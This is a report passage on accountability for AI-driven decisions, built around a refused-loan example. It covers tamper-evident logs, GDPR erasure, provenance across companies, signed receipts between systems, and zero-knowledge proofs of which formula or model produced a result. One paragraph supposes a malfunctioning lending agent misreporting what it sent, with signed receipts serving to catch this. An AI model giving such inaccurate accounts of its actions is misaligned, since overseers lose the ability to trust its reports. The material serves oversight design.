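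Janus and Oathpost go further and withhold the decision or action itself until the record exists. Janus blocks an agent's action, such as a payment, until the log contains the decision that permits it. Oathpost, which Shaw tested, is a service that agents must query before they act, and it returns an error instead of a decision if it cannot write the record.

| Design | Delay | Throughput | Failure tests |
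|---|---|---|---|
| Beshane, record on disk before the receipt | 16 ms per request with four parallel workers | About 242 requests a second | Software tests with damaged, missing and repeated records |
| Beshane, receipt before the record is safe | 0.14 ms per request | About 27,200 requests a second | The same |
| Arslan, Janus | 5.4 ms added for one action at a time, 13.5 ms for eight at once, 65.9 ms for 256 | About 195,000 log entries a second with 256 parallel writers | 225 forced stops of the coordinating program, and 81,033 of the log writer over 72 hours, without damage to the log |
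| Shaw, Oathpost | About 13 ms of a 29 ms decision | 58.5 decisions a second for one customer, with 99% answered within half a second | 70 runs, covering 13 kinds of fault and a fault-free control |

The throughput figures are not comparable because one decision in Janus produces several log entries. All of these measurements come from single computers, and Arslan warns that the virtual machine used for the Janus speed tests may have confirmed disk writes it had not made.

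Shaw's failure tests are the most informative because they compare the log with the decisions clients received. Shaw killed the database, cut the network and filled the disk, among other things, while a test program sent 155,946 requests. The program received 125,112 decisions, and each was in the log exactly once. Shaw then weakened a database setting so that the database confirmed entries before they reached the disk. Over five crashes, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, but the hash chain passed its check every time. This is the same weakness at the newest end of the log, exposed here by an accident rather than a dishonest vendor. Similarly, when Arslan switched from a failed log writer to its copy, one of 40 confirmed entries was missing, and the log still passed verification.

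The faults in Shaw's tests also left records of decisions that had no effect. In 287 cases the log contained a decision but the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers came too late for the client software to use. A "refused" entry is therefore good evidence that the vendor's system reached that result, but weaker evidence that the lender received it.

These results deserve some caution because Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it, and left out power cuts and dishonest operators. The guarantee also holds during an outage only if the customer chooses strict mode, which stops the action from running. By default, Oathpost's client software lets the action proceed and records that it ran without a decision. Janus has a comparable gap when an agent uses its programming library instead of its gateway, because the agent's own software then has to enforce any refusal.

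At 58.5 decisions a second, Oathpost could handle about five million a day, so speed is unlikely to be a good excuse for a lender not to keep a tamper-evident log. The limit would matter for, say, a large platform that screens every post. Adding processors hardly helps, because each entry needs the hash of the one before it. When Beshane went from one worker to eight, throughput stayed at about 243 requests a second and the typical delay rose from 4 to 32 milliseconds. Giving each customer a separate chain works better. In Shaw's tests, four customers together got about three times the throughput of one.

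### Erasing a person from the log

A tamper-evident log conflicts with the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. If the vendor deletes the applicant's entry at her request, the check on the next entry in the chain fails, so a lawful erasure looks like tampering.

The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to comply with a legal duty or deal with legal claims, so a lender could probably refuse a request while a statute requires it to keep the log. The conflict becomes sharper once that requirement ends. An applicant who is considering a lawsuit also has reason to hesitate, since her request may erase her own evidence.

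A common answer is to put only hashes in the log and keep the personal data in a separate store, where the company can delete it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, forbids raw inputs and outputs in log entries for this reason. A hash alone does not hide data that is easy to guess, such as a three-digit score, so the company also has to mix in a secret random value and delete that value together with the data. The remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the applicant, but it is also useless as evidence unless she kept a copy of both the data and the random value. Whether such a hash still counts as personal data is a legal question, and *Agent Audit Trail* tells companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form" when they handle requests.

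For entries that do contain personal data, Sharif proposes a "tombstone". The company deletes the content but keeps the entry's number, time and original hash, and adds a note of when and why it did so. The next entry still refers to the original hash, so a checker can accept the break. In the March 2026 version of the draft, however, no later entry covers the wording of the note. The tombstone also keeps the original signature, which nobody can check once the signed content is gone. Deletion is simpler with a Merkle tree, because the proofs for other records need only the deleted record's hash.

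Another method is to encrypt each person's entries under a separate key and destroy the key on request. The text becomes unreadable, but its encrypted form stays in the log, so the chain remains intact. This works only if the company destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups, and nobody later breaks the encryption, neither of which outsiders can verify.

All of these methods give a dishonest provider a pretext, because it can destroy the key to an embarrassing record and claim that the person asked for erasure. An auditor could ask to see the request, but the request contains the name that the provider was supposed to erase.

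### Draft standards for log formats

An auditor who examines several vendors would like their logs to share a format. International and European standards are unfinished, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has also begun to consider the subject. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a working group that would define, among other things, a common data model for audit records. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held an exploratory session in San Francisco in November, one of the meetings that prompted *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). The session's agenda ruled out presentations of particular drafts and reserved half an hour for debate on the group's scope and charter. Later that month, Shaw still described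 the effort as a session and not a working group.

Meanwhile, individuals have submitted competing drafts. An Internet-Draft is a working document with no official standing, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif renewed *Agent Audit Trail* in August, and Shaw cites an eleventh revision from November, so a vendor that adopted the August text would already be well out of date.

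The drafts also differ on what should happen when logging fails. According to Shaw, the latest version of Sharif's draft requires a record before any high-risk action and adds signed statements that a log is complete. Under another draft, software that only observes an agent should generally let the agent continue if logging fails. In August, the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, introduced a separate standard called TRACE (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). TRACE uses secure hardware to authenticate the evidence that AI agents produce while they run.

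## Tracing a decision across several companies

Even if every company involved in the refused loan keeps a tamper-evident log, an investigator might be unable to tell which entry in the host's log corresponds to which entry in the lender's. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording these connections. Provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it, and researchers already use it to make their computations repeatable. Decision provenance covers the data that led to a decision, how each system processed it, which companies were responsible, and what the decision led to.

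### The loan as a graph

These records form a graph, a set of points joined by lines. W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, has recommended a vocabulary called PROV for such graphs since 2013, so that different systems can exchange provenance. In PROV, a point can be an entity (a thing, such as a file or a score), an activity (something that happens over time, such as running a model) or an agent (whoever bears responsibility). The lines have names such as "used", "was generated by" and "acted on behalf of". W3C's rule for these graphs is that an agent who delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but a court need not follow that rule.

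Suppose we add a credit bureau to the loan graph, and the vendor buys data on the applicant's repayment history and debts from it. The bureau collects reports from people's existing lenders and sends the vendor a new file every night.

| Activity | What it used | What it produced | Responsible company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting credit data | Reports from her existing lenders | Nightly credit file | Bureau |
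| Taking the application | Her form and bank transactions | Application data | Lender |
| Building the prompt | Application data, instructions, page from the guide | Prompt | Vendor |
| Running the model | Prompt, release of 2 March | Income rating of 2 | Host |
| Calculating the score | Income rating, nightly credit file | Score of 583 | Vendor |
| Deciding on the loan | Score, threshold of 600 | Refusal | Lender |

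The rows form a graph because later activities use what earlier ones produce. An investigator can work back from the refusal to the credit file or the prompt, or work forwards, for example from the release of 2 March to every rating it produced and every refusal that followed.

Searching a graph like this takes little computing time. In Nakrani's tests, AuditWeave traced everything that led to the last of 100,000 linked events in about 110 milliseconds. Software can also turn the graph into explanations for the people affected, which is the aim of *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022). For this, the records must follow predictable patterns so that the software can find, say, the date of the credit file.

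### Locating a fault

Suppose the applicant paid off a credit card on 20 February. Under the vendor's formula, this should have raised her points for existing debts from 173 to 195, and her score from 583 to 605, above the threshold. Working back from the refusal, the investigator finds that the lender applied the right threshold and the vendor added the points correctly. However, the vendor calculated the score on 9 March from a credit file dated 16 February, before she paid off the card.

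The bureau's part of the graph shows which company is at fault. If the bureau sent a file on 8 March and no activity at the vendor used it, the vendor failed to import it. If the bureau sent nothing after 16 February, the fault began at the bureau, although the vendor might have to explain why it did not notice for three weeks. The bureau may also have sent a file every night, but the card company had not reported the payment. In that case the file would have a recent date and old contents, so the graph should include the date of each piece of information as well as the date of the file.

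An unannounced model update is harder to find. Suppose the debts were correct, but the host replaced its model on 2 March without telling the vendor, and the new release rates irregular incomes more harshly. The graph of a single refusal would show which release was used, but not that anything was wrong with it, so the investigator has to compare graphs from before and after the change. If similar applicants received a 3 in February and a 2 in March, with the same instructions and the same page from the guide, the new release is the likely cause. This points to the host, but whether the host breached a duty depends on its contract and on how the law divides liability along the chain.

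A path through the graph shows only that something could have affected the decision. Anyone can add up the debts again and see that the correct figure would have changed the result. To test whether the change of model affected the result, the host would have to run the applicant's prompt many times on both releases, if it still had the old release.

### A fault at a real credit bureau

Something similar happened at Equifax, an American credit bureau. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024), a code change on 17 March 2022 made some scoring models use a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, and the fault lasted about three weeks. Fortune (2022), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that wrong scores went to lenders including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, and that disclosure began only in May. The lenders therefore heard nothing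 for at least 40 days after the investigation started.

Applicants and their lenders had little chance of finding the error. An Equifax spokesperson said in National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* that the information in people's credit reports did not change. An applicant who checked her report would have found it correct, and her lender saw only a plausible score. Equifax held the evidence of the fault, which was in the software version and the date it used.

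Equifax then had to trace the error's effects. It estimated that the error had lowered the scores of about 76,000 New Yorkers, and it offered to reimburse lenders that corrected their customers' interest rates. Reimbursement does not help people who were refused credit outright. According to Newsday, New York's attorney general said the error may have caused some residents "to be denied credit". To find those people, someone would have to combine Equifax's list of altered scores with each lender's thresholds and decisions.

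The consequences have lasted for years. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement that may cover about 4 million people. Equifax denies wrongdoing and says that scores changed by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 people.

The case shows that faults of this kind happen and that lenders can be among the last to learn of them. It doesn't show that decision provenance works, because none of these accounts mentions anyone using it. Singh and colleagues propose it using hypothetical examples and report no experiment.

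### Where the trail breaks

In their 2023 paper on supply chains, Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". They think companies generally know their direct partners, and perhaps their partners' partners, but may know nothing about companies further away. The lender deals with the vendor and may have heard of the host and the bureau, but it probably doesn't know about the card company that reported late. The chain can also differ from one decision to the next. For example, a camera system might contact a separate recognition service only when it detects a face. A list of suppliers in a contract therefore cannot replace a record of each decision.

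The two ways to capture data flows are both hard to use across companies. Programmers can add recording code to each application, but this captures only the flows they thought to record. Or the operating system can observe all the data that passes between programs. Singh and colleagues say this is less likely to miss something, but it produces very large records and works only within one operating environment. They expect a real system to combine several methods, and somebody then has to reconcile the records.

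Even complete records may be hard to match across companies. The lender may file the case under an application number, while the vendor and the host each use their own request numbers. Without a shared number, the investigator has to match entries by time. If the host's clock is ten seconds slow, the host logs the vendor's 10:14:07 request as 10:13:57, and on a busy morning the entry closest to 10:14:07 may belong to another applicant. To prevent this, the vendor could send its request number with each prompt and ask the host to store it. The two companies could also compare hashes of the prompt, if they hash exactly the same text.

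Hosted models leave another gap in the records. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026), an article for an association of privacy professionals, explains that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. The host may update the model, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

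Jankov and Piernot's main point is that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. In American lending, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and "the model rejected you" is not enough, according to *Pramana* (2026), a proposed system for checking the claims of AI agents. An American lender that received only the score of 583 would have to give the applicant a reason, but could not do so without the vendor's help. If it guessed "affordability" when the real cause was an irregular income, she might spend months trying to fix the wrong problem.

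Some companies may prefer not to know who else handles their data because, as Singh and colleagues point out, provenance records concern responsibilities that can have onerous consequences. Not knowing is sometimes a legal advantage too. Cobbe and colleagues cite a ruling by the EU's highest court that people have a right to know who received their personal data, but a company that does not know the recipients' identities can name categories of recipient instead. A lender that had never asked where the vendor sends bank transactions might therefore answer "technology suppliers", and the applicant would not learn that the host exists.

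Records can also clear a company. A bureau that can prove it sent the file of 8 March has good reason to keep that proof. Companies that expect to be in the right therefore have the strongest incentive to keep records. An investigator may reasonably be suspicious of a missing record, but it does not prove fault, because gaps also result from carelessness.

### Receipts between systems

Tracing is harder when AI agents send the requests. Suppose the lender replaces its loan officer with an agent that orders the score and records the refusal. If the agent malfunctions, its log may also be wrong. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) therefore proposes that the service an agent contacts should write the record. In the proposed protocol, Sello, the service signs a receipt that lists the type of action, the time, the result and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so only the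 agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log.

In the loan case, the vendor would sign a receipt for the agent's request. If the agent reported sending three months of transactions but had sent only two, the hash in the receipt would not match the three-month file. A receipt is 467 bytes, and creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests on a laptop, not counting the time to reach a public log.

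Sello also deals with one problem of unreliable clocks. A thief who steals the vendor's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt. Once the vendor has revoked the key, Sello accepts a receipt only if the log received it before the revocation, so a forged receipt submitted later is rejected whatever date it carries.

Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses. An agent that bypasses the participating services leaves no receipts, a log operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and a service could collude with the company that runs the agent. A more basic problem for the loan is that Sello assumes the agent or its operator is the suspect. If the vendor is the suspect, the receipt is the vendor's own account, and the signature only prevents the vendor from changing that account later. By Figuera's count, no services issue these receipts in 2026.

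*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also has the receiving organisation keep the record, in its own signed log, but it has so far run only in simulation. The log contains only the actions the organisation allowed, not requests it rejected. A Sello receipt can record a rejected request, which would matter if, for instance, the lender's agent had asked for a corrected score and the vendor's system had refused.

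Receipts must also refer to the right events. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, built a program that checks a bundle of signed evidence without access to the companies' systems. They tested it on invented healthcare cases, each with a referral, an order for an MRI scan, a result and an insurance claim. In 200 checks, they replaced the result behind a claim with a different genuine result, such as an earlier one for the same patient. The original program accepted all 200 because every signature was valid. They then required each claim to include a signed reference to a specific result and its place in the log, and the corrected program rejected all 200. The checks reused ten cases, so they confirm that the correction works but do not measure how often it would fail in practice.

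The same confusion could occur with the loan if the vendor produced a rating that carried the host's valid signature but belonged to another application. To rule this out, the vendor's signed score would have to include a hash of the exact rating it used, and the host's signed rating would have to include a hash of the prompt. Alshammari and Bahsi also say that an entry in the sender's log does not prove that anyone received the message, and that only a receipt signed by the receiver can support that claim. Their program took about 0.3 seconds to check a claim against a history of 80 signed log states and 0.85 seconds for 1,200, so it would need a faster method for a log that runs for years.

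Receipts can also prevent a bad decision. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system in which an agent cannot take a high-risk action until independent sources have signed each fact that the action depends on. Every signature applies to one action and expires after a set time. If the lender had required a debt figure that the bureau had signed within the past day, the credit file of 16 February would have been too old and the system would have blocked the refusal. The system checks who signed a fact and when, but not whether the fact is true, so it would not catch a late report from the card company. Collecting the signatures also adds delay, which may be acceptable for a loan but not for routine, high-volume decisions.

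All four designs are prototypes or simulations. They suggest that signing and checking receipts is technically feasible, but they do not test whether companies that might be blamed for a decision would agree to sign.

### Contractual rights to records

A deployer can make a supplier's cooperation a condition of the purchase. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies could use contracts to secure the right to see how others use their data and services. The EU's GDPR already requires this in part. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. Their contract must let the controller audit the processor.

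Cobbe and colleagues find that AI providers typically describe themselves as processors to minimise their responsibilities. A provider that claims to be a processor should also accept audits by its customers. But the audit right concerns data protection, so the host could argue that it covers how the company stores bank transactions but not why a new model rates irregular incomes lower.

The lender would therefore need more specific terms that require the vendor to report the model version with every score, give notice before any change of model, keep records for as long as a dispute might last, and preserve them when someone complains. The lender has no contract with the host or the bureau, so the vendor would have to obtain the same rights from both and pass them on. If the host refuses to give the vendor its version records, the vendor can't reliably tell the lender which version produced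 a score.

Customers' weak bargaining power is a serious obstacle to tracing decisions. Large AI providers often offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to how much each side depends on the other, since a small customer may rely on the provider for its whole product, while the provider hardly notices the loss of one customer. A large bank could perhaps negotiate for better records, but a small lender probably could not.

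There is also little evidence that such terms work. Singh and colleagues recommend them but don't describe a customer that used one to investigate a decision. In the Equifax case, New York's attorney general obtained a commitment on the control of software changes, which is closely related to record-keeping. Almost three years after the faulty code change, Equifax agreed to update its change-control policies as part of a $725,000 settlement, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025).

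## Proving that a secret rule was applied

A contract might entitle the lender to version numbers and request logs, but the vendor is unlikely to hand over its scoring formula. The formula is its product, and borrowers who knew it could arrange their finances to suit it. The applicant can still reasonably ask whether the vendor scored her by the same formula as everyone else. With the right cryptography, the vendor can prove that it did without revealing the formula.

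### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker applies the same procedure to everybody and has not designed it to disadvantage a particular person. They take the idea from American due process law. In 1894, for instance, the Supreme Court found that a woman in a dispute with a railway company had received due process because her rights were determined by general laws rather than laws made to affect her individually.

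"Accountable Algorithms" sets four conditions for decisions made by software. The decision-maker must use the same rule for every decision. It must fix and record the rule before it knows whom the decisions will concern. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision. Any random numbers the rule needs must come from a source that no interested party controls.

When a rule was written matters because a rule can target someone without naming her. A postcode, a gender and a month of birth are often enough to pick out one person. If the vendor wrote its formula on 9 March with her application already on file, it could subtract 50 points for her combination of the three and still truthfully say the formula applies to everyone.

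Procedural regularity is a modest standard. A vendor can meet it with a formula that marks down every freelancer, provided the vendor set the formula in advance and applies it consistently.

### Why publishing the source code falls short

Kroll and colleagues argue that making the vendor publish its code is neither a sufficient remedy nor always a necessary one. Even experts are bad at predicting what a program will do from its code. Programmers hold contests to write code that looks innocent to a reviewer but misbehaves, for example by miscounting votes. Unauthorised code also went undetected for years in network security devices made by Juniper, although experts had reviewed such products closely.

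Running the code helps only for the inputs somebody tries. A formula with ten fields of 100 possible values each has 10²⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. There is also a theoretical limit, because Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property.

The published code may also differ from the code that ran. Some American jurisdictions have tested and certified their voting software and then used an uncertified update. If a program draws random numbers, running it again may give a different answer. And if it learns from each decision, the published version will be out of date by the next decision.

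A decision-maker does not always have to publish a rule to prove that it was applied. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, used together, can mathematically link a particular decision to a particular rule while keeping both secret.

### Commitments

To commit to a document m, such as its formula, the vendor picks a random number r and publishes the value

c = Commit(m; r)

It can later open the commitment by disclosing m and r, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with c. A sound commitment is hiding, meaning that c reveals practically nothing about m to someone who does not know r. It is also binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a different document m′ and a number r′ with Commit(m′; r′) = c. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope, although a commitment needs no guarding and anyone may copy it.

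In a toy version, the vendor commits to a number m by choosing another number r, dividing 2ᵐ × 3ʳ by 23 and publishing the remainder. If m = 3 and r = 4, the product is 8 × 81 = 648 and the published remainder is 4. An outsider can't learn m from this remainder, because every other value of m also gives 4 with a suitable r. For example, m = 0 and r = 3 give 4. The toy version therefore hides m but does not bind the vendor to it, since the vendor could later claim to have committed to 0. Real versions use numbers so large that nobody knows how to find a second pair of m and r that gives the same remainder.

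The vendor has to publish c somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or an official gazette. This shows that the formula existed by then and has not changed since.

A vendor can defeat a commitment by committing to gibberish, or by claiming to have lost the random number when a court asks for it. When a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence, American federal courts may presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party, and Kroll and colleagues suggest treating these vendors similarly. That would punish the vendor, but the applicant still wouldn't know which formula the vendor had used.

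### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) formally defines the three properties such a proof needs. Completeness means that if the statement is true and the prover follows the method, the verifier accepts with probability 1. Soundness means that a prover with realistic computing power and no valid secret data has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted. Zero knowledge means that a program without the secret could produce messages that the verifier cannot tell apart from the prover's, so the prover's messages do not reveal the secret.

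The toy commitments can be used in a simple proof. Suppose the three parts of the applicant's score are 3, 1 and 2, and the vendor commits to them with the random numbers 4, 2 and 3. The commitments are 4, 18 and 16. The vendor then announces that the total is 6 and that its random numbers add to 9. To check the total, the applicant's lawyer multiplies the three commitments to get 1,152, divides by 23 and finds a remainder of 2. The lawyer then commits to 6 with the random number 9, which also gives 2. The three hidden numbers therefore add to 6, and the lawyer has learned nothing else about them.

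Real formulas also involve multiplication, comparisons and lookups. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that proof software rewrites a program as a long list of additions and multiplications, with tables for operations that do not fit that form. The software then encodes every intermediate result in a polynomial, a very long algebraic expression, and commits to it.

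The verifier checks the polynomial's value at a few random points instead of reading the whole polynomial. This works because two different polynomials whose highest power of x is a million can have the same value at no more than a million points. Chen and colleagues use a number system with more than 10⁷⁶ points, so a false polynomial would pass a random check with a probability of at most about one in 10⁷⁰. In practice, the software derives the "random" points from a hash of the commitments, so the vendor can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it years later.

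### From the formula to the refusal

Kroll and colleagues' method has four steps when applied to the loan. For simplicity, the income rating counts as one of the inputs here.

| Date | What the vendor publishes | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Commitment A to the formula | Writing the formula after seeing her application |
| 9 March | Commitment B to her data | Replacing her data later |
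| 9 March | Commitment C to her score of 583 | Changing the score later |
| 9 March | A proof that formula A, applied to data B, gives score C | Scoring her with a different formula |

The vendor gives the applicant the random numbers for B and C but not for A. She can confirm that B contains all three months of her transactions, that C contains 583 and that the proof is valid. If another applicant has a valid proof that refers to the same A, the vendor scored both of them with the same formula. The proof also shows that A contains a formula rather than gibberish, since the vendor cannot prove that it ran a formula that does not exist.

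If she sues, a court can order the vendor to open the commitment A and hand over the formula under a confidentiality order. The vendor can't then substitute a more defensible formula. It could, however, have published one commitment for men and another for women from the start, and each group would have received valid proofs. The commitments therefore belong in a single public log, preferably one with outside witnesses.

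### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues work through a harder case, in which the decision depends on chance. Every year the US State Department runs a lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas. According to their 2016 account, the Department groups applicants by country of birth and puts each group in random order. It then takes as many people from the top of each list as a statutory formula allows and checks whether they are eligible.

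Some applicants suspect that the Department picks people it favours. This suspicion can endanger winners, whose neighbours may take a visa as evidence of secret work for the United States. Programming errors also led the Department to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery.

Publishing the software would not prove that the draw was fair. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw. An official could also run the program thousands of times in a few minutes and keep the result they preferred. Publishing the list of applicants would help outsiders check the draw, but many applicants don't want anyone to know that they applied.

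The first change is to make the program repeatable. It takes one random number, called a seed, and calculates all its other "random" choices from it, so the same seed always gives the same winners. It then matters who chooses the seed. In the United States, an employee of a lottery association secretly installed software on the computer that made the draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

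One solution is to combine numbers from people who do not trust each other. Suppose the Department picks 47 and publishes a commitment to it. A public ceremony with numbered balls then produces 68. The seed is the last two digits of the sum, 115, so it is 15. The Department fixed its number before the ceremony, and the people at the ceremony did not know that number, so neither side could control the result. The seed is random if either number is random, as long as the two sides do not cooperate. Real seeds are much longer, and applicants could add numbers of their own.

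Mixing sources of randomness is sensible because each has its faults. In 1969, the United States drew birthdays to decide whom to conscript, and statisticians later found that the draw had favoured some months, although nobody had tampered with it. A government institute publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust it because it once standardised a generator that probably contained a back door for American intelligence.

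A fair seed is not enough if officials can rearrange the applications. If the program assigns random numbers to applications in order, an official who knows the seed can move a friend's application to a winning place in the queue. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest calculating each applicant's number from the seed and the application itself. The Department must also commit to all the applications before the ceremony. Otherwise an official could keep making small changes to a friend's application, such as adding commas, until it won.

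After the draw, the Department publishes a proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications and the seed, produced the announced winners. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing any names.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that officials running the lottery could add invented applicants and give any places these won to anyone they liked, and the proof would still be valid. Research on secure voting offers ways to prevent this, but they are complicated. The paper also leaves out the full technical analysis, so the lottery is still only a proposed design.

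The language model's replies are partly random, so the vendor could also affect the loan decision by sending the applicant's prompt five times and keeping the lowest rating, even though each reply would have a valid proof. To prevent this, the host would have to derive the random seed from something the vendor cannot influence and allow only one rating per application.

### Secret surveillance orders and the case for proofs in law

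*AUDIT* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that MIT researchers built for court-ordered electronic surveillance, a process even more secret than credit scoring. In the United States, judges often seal surveillance orders, and the technology companies that carry them out may not tell the people concerned. One judge had proposed attaching a public cover sheet with a few facts about each case. The system was meant to give the public more assurance than this without alerting suspects.

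In one design, judges, law enforcement agencies and companies each publish cryptographic commitments to what they do, then prove in zero knowledge that their actions are consistent with one another. For example, an agency might prove that the data it requested falls within an order a judge has committed to. The designers can adjust how much each proof discloses.

The system also produces statistics through multi-party computation, a way for several people to calculate a result without showing each other their data. Suppose three judges approved 12, 7 and 5 orders. The first judge splits 12 into 40, −31 and 3, keeps one part and sends one to each colleague. The others do the same with their numbers. Each judge then adds the three parts they hold and announces the sum. These three sums add up to 24, the total number of orders approved, and no judge has revealed an individual count.

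Frankle and colleagues report that these methods run efficiently at the scale of the whole federal judiciary. This is good evidence that the methods are fast enough when the statements are simple, but weaker evidence that they are fast enough for long calculations such as those in a language model.

Lawyers have made a broader case for such proofs. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes situations in which someone must either reveal too much or prove nothing. TargetSmart, an American political data company, alleged in a 2018 lawsuit that it had shown its source code and client information to a prospective investor that turned out to represent its main competitor. A confidentiality agreement allows a company to claim damages after a leak but cannot undo it, whereas a zero-knowledge proof reduces the amount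 of information the company has to disclose.

The same dilemma arises when a public body must show that it used an approved algorithm but fears that people will exploit the details. Bamberger and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs for such cases and for trade-secret lawsuits. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent these proofs in 1985, co-wrote both this article and the MIT study, so she is likely to be somewhat enthusiastic about them.

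One drawback of a zero-knowledge proof is that it establishes only the exact claim specified beforehand, so an expert has no chance to notice a different problem, as they might while reading the source code.

### Proving which model produced an output

A machine-learning model is also a calculation, so the same method applies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. The provider holds a model f with parameters θ, the numbers set during training, and receives an input x. The provider then publishes commitments to θ and x, the output y, and a proof that y = f_θ(x), meaning that running the model with those parameters on x produces y.

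In the loan case, the host would commit to each release of its model. If it secretly replaced the model on 2 March, its next proof would not match the old commitment, and the vendor would find out the same day.

Some lenders already use such proofs. Allen and colleagues describe Qiro, a blockchain-based lender that runs its credit-risk models privately and publishes proofs so investors can confirm that the stated model produced the scores. These proofs protect investors, but the method would also allow a lender to give similar proofs to borrowers.

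Models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, but proof systems need whole numbers. The software therefore converts the model, and the converted version can give slightly different results. Chen and colleagues found that an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 76.0% after conversion. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention relative errors of up to one in a thousand. Even an error this small could change a borderline rating and, in the applicant's case, the decision. The safest course is to use the converted model for the real decision as well, so that the proof covers the calculation the provider actually ran.

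### What a proof costs

Proofs for small models take little computation in absolute terms. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a credit-risk model with about 7,800 parameters on a desktop computer, and Chen and colleagues tested much larger models on a server with four terabytes of memory and no graphics processors.

| Test | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
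| Scaramuzza and colleagues | Credit risk, 7,800 parameters | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 21 KB |
| Chen and colleagues | BERT, 110 million parameters, one token | 15 minutes | 27 seconds | 4.9 MB |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters, two tokens | 23 minutes | 63 seconds | 6.5 MB |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters, one token | 44 minutes | 100 seconds | 22.9 MB |

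Proving a result takes far longer than computing it, even for the smallest models. In another test by Scaramuzza and colleagues, a simple formula with 110 parameters took about 5 millionths of a second to run and 0.6 seconds to prove, which is more than 100,000 times as long. A lender that makes a few thousand decisions a day could easily wait 0.6 seconds for each proof, but not 44 minutes for each token.

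Newer systems that use graphics processors are far faster. *Sable* (2026) reports between 0.48 and 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a 32-billion-parameter model. An older system, zkLLM, needed 30.2 picoseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Part of the difference comes from better hardware.

Suppose the vendor's prompt, with its 212 bank transactions, is 5,000 tokens long. At Sable's rates, a proof for the 32-billion-parameter model would take between 77 seconds and two minutes. This is a rough estimate because some of the work grows faster than the length of the prompt. The lender took more than six hours to confirm the refusal, so a delay of two minutes would not have mattered. At two minutes per proof, one graphics processor could produce about 720 proofs a day, so a vendor with 5,000 applications a day would need seven processors.

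*Sable* does not yet offer zero knowledge, so its proofs could leak something about the model or the transactions. That matters little if the model is public and the proof goes only to a regulator that is allowed to see the data anyway. Another new system, FlashProve, does include zero knowledge. *Sable* reports that FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter in use. That figure is for a much larger model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time. Secrecy may therefore add less proving time than one might expect.

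The provider has to commit to each new release of a model, which takes additional time. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, this took a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for a model with 13 billion. That would be negligible for a provider that updates its model every month.

Proof sizes depend on the method. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model piece by piece, and the proof for each piece is about 3.6 KB regardless of the piece's size. In the same tests, the proofs of a widely used older tool grew to more than 14 MB. But a complete model requires many of these small proofs, and the reported time for one the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is an extrapolation.

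Proofs are still impractical for the largest models. If a model used a trillion parameters per token, proving the same 5,000 tokens would take between 40 minutes and an hour at Sable's rates, if the software worked at that size at all. For an AI agent that reads hundreds of thousands of tokens for one task, it would take days.

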